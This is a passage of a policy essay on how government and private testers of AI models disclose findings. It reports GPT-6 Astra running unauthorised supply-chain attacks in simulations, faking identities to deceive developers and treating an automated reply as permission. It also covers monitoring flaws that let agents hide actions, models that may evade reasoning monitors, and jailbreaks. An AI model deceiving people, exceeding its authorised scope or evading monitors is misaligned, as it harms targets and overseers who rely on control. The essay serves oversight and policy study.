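It is also uncertain how many buyers act on such reports. DeepSeek's popularity rose steeply before the first evaluation appeared, and no source measures whether the evaluation slowed that rise. The Decoder notes that Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding assistant, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Some businesses will accept a known weakness for a low enough price. They can still use a report on any model, foreign or domestic, to decide which precautions to take.

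### UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models

UK AISI has published work on Chinese models and separate evaluations of named American ones, including Mythos Preview. Its July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro classified models as open-weight or closed-weight, and the text does not mention any developer's nationality. UK AISI selected the two because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and compared them with named models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

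UK AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The institute concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

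The study also found that safeguards did little to hinder the testers. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when asked again. Price was not a major obstacle either, since a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

UK AISI's tone is very different from that of the American announcement of 2025. It first describes the benefits of open-weight models, which customers can run privately, adapt and rely on not to change. It then warns that releasing a highly cyber-capable model with open weights creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". As stated, this argument that released copies cannot be repaired would apply to a model from any country.

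The contrast has limits. Both open-weight models in the study were Chinese, so UK AISI did not show what it would publish about an American one. UK AISI also has less reason to protect the companies it names, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not British. The closest to a domestic developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, and the study's text does not name any of its models.

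Even so, the study shows why a warning about foreign models depends on publishing results for American ones. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare for abilities that will soon be available without safeguards. They can use that time only if they know what the closed models can already do. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and completed the same 32-step attack. A British or American company that read UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April had about three months' notice of what Kimi K3 would be able to do in July.

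## Can a tester fix first and publish afterwards?

A tester can report most flaws privately, give the developer time to fix them, and then publish. Private assessors and UK AISI both did something close to this in 2026. The approach fails if the developer can block publication. It also makes little sense for a capability, because no repair will come and waiting only delays the warning.

### Four levels of disclosure

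*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* distinguishes four levels of public disclosure. It covers private assessors who work inside a company, but the levels apply equally well to government testing. At every level, the developer receives the full findings first.

| Level | What the public learns | What the level gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | All outside pressure to fix a serious problem |
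| A statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Any way to tell a good result from a bad one |
| A summary | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | The evidence that readers would need to check the conclusions |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | Time, and some protection for vulnerabilities and trade secrets |

Developers are likely to accept the lower levels more readily. But saying only that a model was tested can mislead, since a careless reader may assume that it passed. CAISI has disclosed even less about much of its work, giving a total for its evaluations without naming most of the models.

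A summary is probably enough for most buyers and legislators. Other testers and rival developers have more use for a detailed report, because it lets them see how the assessor found a weakness and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

An exit clause lets a developer block publication after seeing the findings, which reduces the promised report to a statement of the review's purpose and dates. A developer will most want to use the clause when the findings are bad.

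Suppose ten developers accept reviews on terms that let them block publication, and the three with bad results do so. If assessors announce none of the reviews, readers see only seven good reports and may conclude that the industry is in good order. Requiring assessors to announce every review could cast unfair suspicion on a company that was protecting a trade secret, but readers would know which three reports were missing and could ask those companies why.

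A right to redact is a milder power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. However, bad news about a product is nearly always commercially sensitive. The paper therefore proposes that assessors keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

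### What METR could publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked under several sets of terms in 2026. It had the most freedom with its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information, including answers to a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities and their own use of AI, and METR could publish without their approval.

The report drew on a review at Anthropic in March, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The system covered only activity it had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing one setting could let an agent's work go unmonitored. Anthropic fixed a different monitoring bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Both flaws later became public, although METR removed some supporting context without marking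 each omission.

METR had less freedom when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account of 26 June, METR (2026) warned readers that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A right of approval can be stronger than an exit clause, because the developer can negotiate the wording as well as block the whole report.

In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, but the investigators could comment on the redactions. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. This statement reveals none of the developer's secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust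 the rest of the report.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had no such right in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the patches. The public therefore learned of the flaws 72 days after the review ended, when OpenAI had already announced a repair, and had no independent evidence that the repair worked.

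Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that assessors should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, which they find hard to share with one another privately. Scientists outside the industry could form their own views. People could also judge the assessors, because a verdict without evidence looks the same whether it comes from a rigorous assessor or a friendly one.

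This last point is persuasive, because readers who see the evidence mostly have to trust the assessor's honesty, while readers of a summary also have to trust its judgement. But the argument works better for an investigation of how agents behaved than for a test of safeguards, where the best evidence that a jailbreak works is often the jailbreak itself. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and her team kept its prompts and code private.

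### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

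Apollo's terms are the most fully documented, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes them at length. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether its models could work covertly against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, each giving its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

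OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

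Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish what it found there. Without the logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that the refusal limited its conclusion about monitoring. That would prompt questions, but the public still wouldn't learn that the system had been off.

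The other agreements allow less publication or leave more undecided about what can be published. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The four independent organisations therefore differ greatly in what they could examine and report, and a reader told only that four had assessed OpenAI would miss this.

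Critics have focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She added that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may interview. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how such a review runs in practice, though they may hold a grudge.

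OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for these assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

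The rule on unfavourable findings improves on the approval METR needed in June. But OpenAI doesn't need to redact information it never shows an assessor, so the limits on access may now matter more than the limits on publication. Apollo's right to describe those limits is the best protection readers have, provided Apollo uses it freely.

### When the tester is a government

UK AISI and CAISI also depend on developers' consent, and it is unclear what right developers have to review or redact the institutes' reports. But unlike private assessors, the institutes are already part of government, so if a developer blocked a public report, some officials who could act on the finding would still know about it. *Embedded Assessments*, by contrast, proposes that assessors take a serious unresolved concern first to the company's head of safety, then to its board, and only in exceptional cases to a government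 body.

The disadvantage is that an institute's own government might block its report, in addition to the risk, shared with private assessors, that the developer will. The White House halted CAISI's reports in June 2026 without any developer having to invoke an exit clause. A rule allowing redactions only for sensitive details would need to bind ministers and White House officials as well as companies.

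A bare statement that a model was tested is also more misleading when the tester is a government, because buyers will probably take "tested by the government" as a stronger sign of approval than "tested by a non-profit".

If the law requires a developer to accept an audit, the developer can't threaten to refuse one, which should weaken its position when it negotiates with the auditor over publication. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes an Illinois law that will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California has passed a law for certifying verification organisations, but it does not oblige developers to use one.

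### UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI launched it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI described some of the institute's results in its system card that day. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September.

In UK AISI's simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in almost 30% of runs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)). Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

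The system card had given a lower figure for malicious action, about 12 per cent, but the two sets of runs probably differed in design. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse. Astra may again have recognised the simulation, but the institute thought the model might attempt such attacks outside one. Astra occasionally completed an attack even when its instructions limited the scope to the listed local systems, so customers should not rely on instructions alone.

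The report was particularly useful because OpenAI's launch announcement had given the opposite impression. OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model and described a test based on lessons from the Hugging Face attack. In that test, run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, includes another favourable comparison, in which a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. These results can all be correct, since the tests set different tasks. But a buyer who had read only the announcement might have thought OpenAI had solved the problem.

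No public account documents a change to Astra in response to UK AISI's finding, or a retest. But OpenAI did revise its system card on 9 September to add that finding no failures in its own alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour and that monitoring may also be necessary. However, OpenAI had reported that models like Astra could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

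The case therefore shows that a government can test a model before launch and publish an unwelcome result soon afterwards, but not that it can get the problem fixed in between.

### Proposals for staged publication

One proposal is to give different recipients different amounts of information. The developer needs the wording of a jailbreak, a hospital needs to know which of its systems are at risk, and a legislator needs to know whether the developer responded. The escalation route in *Embedded Assessments* is similar. A government body would receive a largely unredacted report, and the public would read a redacted one.

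Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking during the waiting period, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and 64 per cent with 50. So a tester can safely send exact methods to only a few people, but a general warning to many. Private tiers also favour whoever is on the list, and officials may be tempted to leave a finding in one tier indefinitely. Each tier should therefore have an end date, after which the next group receives its version.

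*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes publishing results both with and without safeguards. UK AISI's Astra report shows why both are necessary. Its simulations with the classifiers off indicated what the model might do if somebody got round the classifiers, but did not measure how often an ordinary customer would encounter the behaviour.

Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 30 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 1 per cent with them. A small firm using the developer's service cares mostly about the 1 per cent. A security agency also cares about the 30 per cent, because a new jailbreak or theft of the model could suddenly return the rate to that level. The lower figure should therefore be published with a date and a description of the safeguards, while the higher one should stay valid until the model changes. Measuring both takes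 more testing time, which is scarce before a launch.

The third proposal is for the institute to write the public summary itself. OpenAI chose when to describe the ChatGPT Agent flaws and what to include. An institute can be selective too, but it has less reason to make a product look good. It can also use the same format for every developer, which makes results easier to compare.

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report is a partial example to follow. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that the institute presented the report as data for decision makers and avoided policy recommendations. That restraint probably makes the report easier for developers to tolerate. But to help buyers, a summary would also need to name the model and, as *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends for private verifiers, specify the version, the controls in place and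 anything the tester excluded.

These proposals fit together well. The institute would write the summary, include results with and without safeguards, and release the details in stages.

### One flaw, from private report to publication

A hypothetical case shows how this could work. An institute finds a jailbreak 28 days before a closed model launches. The jailbreak gets the model to help with cyber-attacks, took an expert five hours to develop, and works on 18 of 20 test requests. Under the agreement, which has no exit clause, the fix is due 11 days before launch and publication is due 45 days after the report.

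| Day | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The institute reports the jailbreak | The developer gets everything, and the national cyber agency gets a short warning |
| 7 | The institute finds that the jailbreak also works on a rival's model | The rival gets the wording |
| 17 | The developer delivers its first fix | The institute gets the revised model |
| 21 | The first retest fails | The developer gets the new results |
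| 25 | The developer delivers a second fix | The institute gets the revised model |
| 28 | The developer launches the model | The public gets a two-sentence notice |
| 35 | The second retest succeeds | The developer and the cyber agency get the results |
| 45 | The institute publishes its summary | The public gets the finding and the outcome, without the wording |
| 180 | The institute reviews what it withheld | The public gets any detail that is no longer dangerous |

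On day 21, the original jailbreak fails on all 20 requests, but the testers reword it in 40 minutes and the new version works on 15. The developer could claim a fix based on the first result, although it has only blocked one prompt and left the weakness open. It then retrains its filter, which takes until day 25 and leaves too little time for a proper retest before launch.

In the launch notice, the institute states that it found a weakness in the model's safeguards and has not yet confirmed the latest repair. Developers would dislike the notice, and it might encourage criminals to look for the weakness during the first week. But buyers also choose products during that week, and the developer could avoid the notice by delaying the launch until the retest. If the weakness were severe and easy to rediscover, the institute could reasonably postpone the notice until day 35.

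In the second retest, an expert works for 25 hours without finding a general jailbreak, and 100 reworded versions of the old one all fail. If those versions are a fair sample, their true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. With only 20 versions, it could have been as high as about 14 per cent. The summary should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the result.

On day 38, the developer receives a draft and has five days to correct errors or request redactions. It asks the institute to remove a description of how its filter scores requests, which could help an attacker, and to leave out the failed first fix, which is embarrassing. The institute removes the description but keeps the failed fix in. The published summary gives the five hours, the 18 successes, both fixes and both retests. It also states that there was a redaction and that the redaction does not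 affect the conclusion.

The publication date has to stay fixed even if the launch moves. Otherwise, a developer could postpone the launch and use the model internally for a year while keeping the finding secret. If the developer has fixed nothing by day 45, the institute publishes that the flaw exists and how severe it is, labels it as open, and still withholds the wording. Disclosure deadlines for software flaws seem to speed up repairs in a similar way, but only if developers believe the tester will keep to them.

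If the rival needs longer, the institute can leave its name out until a second deadline passes.

### The same timetable for a capability

Suppose instead that the institute finds, on the same day, that the model can take over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts with its safeguards off. The private report on day 0 is still useful, because the developer can restrict access or strengthen its monitoring. But neither step removes the ability, so the deadline for a fix has no clear meaning. A retest could check whether the restrictions work, but the model's score with safeguards off would stay about the same.

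Waiting until day 45 would therefore leave hospitals uninformed for 17 days after launch without producing a repair. Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to isolate its oldest equipment. If it first hears of the result on day 45, it would finish 77 days after launch, compared with 32 days if it received a confidential warning on day 0. The warning would only need to describe the kind of attack and the precautions that would help, so it could leave out the names of the developer and the unreleased model.

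The institute should tell defenders about a capability first and the public on launch day, when customers can start trying the model. The public summary would give the score, the number of attempts, the conditions and any restrictions the developer had adopted. The institute would keep the simulation's design private so that it could reuse the test. If the model had found an unknown weakness in real software during the test, the institute would report it separately to the software's maker and set an ordinary disclosure deadline, because the weakness, unlike the model's skill, can be patched.

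UK AISI's results of 1 December 2026 are an example of a government dealing with such a finding. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. The director said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

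The government shared the findings with several audiences in turn. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the Prime Minister saw them before he made a statement on AI the day before publication. The public received the results together with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. That advice included fixing vulnerabilities within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre admitted that none of the advice was new, but the results gave organisations a reason to act on it quickly.

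UK AISI also explained the limits of its test. It had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the launched model had stricter protections. The reply is relevant, but the warning is still necessary because those protections control who can use the skill through OpenAI's service and do not remove the skill itself.

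The weak point was the timing, because the report came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after it released GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI may have needed that time to run and check such a long test, so the delay does not show that it held back a finished result. Operators may also have had private warnings. But organisations that relied on the published report had no notice before either launch, and there was no fix for the institute to wait for.
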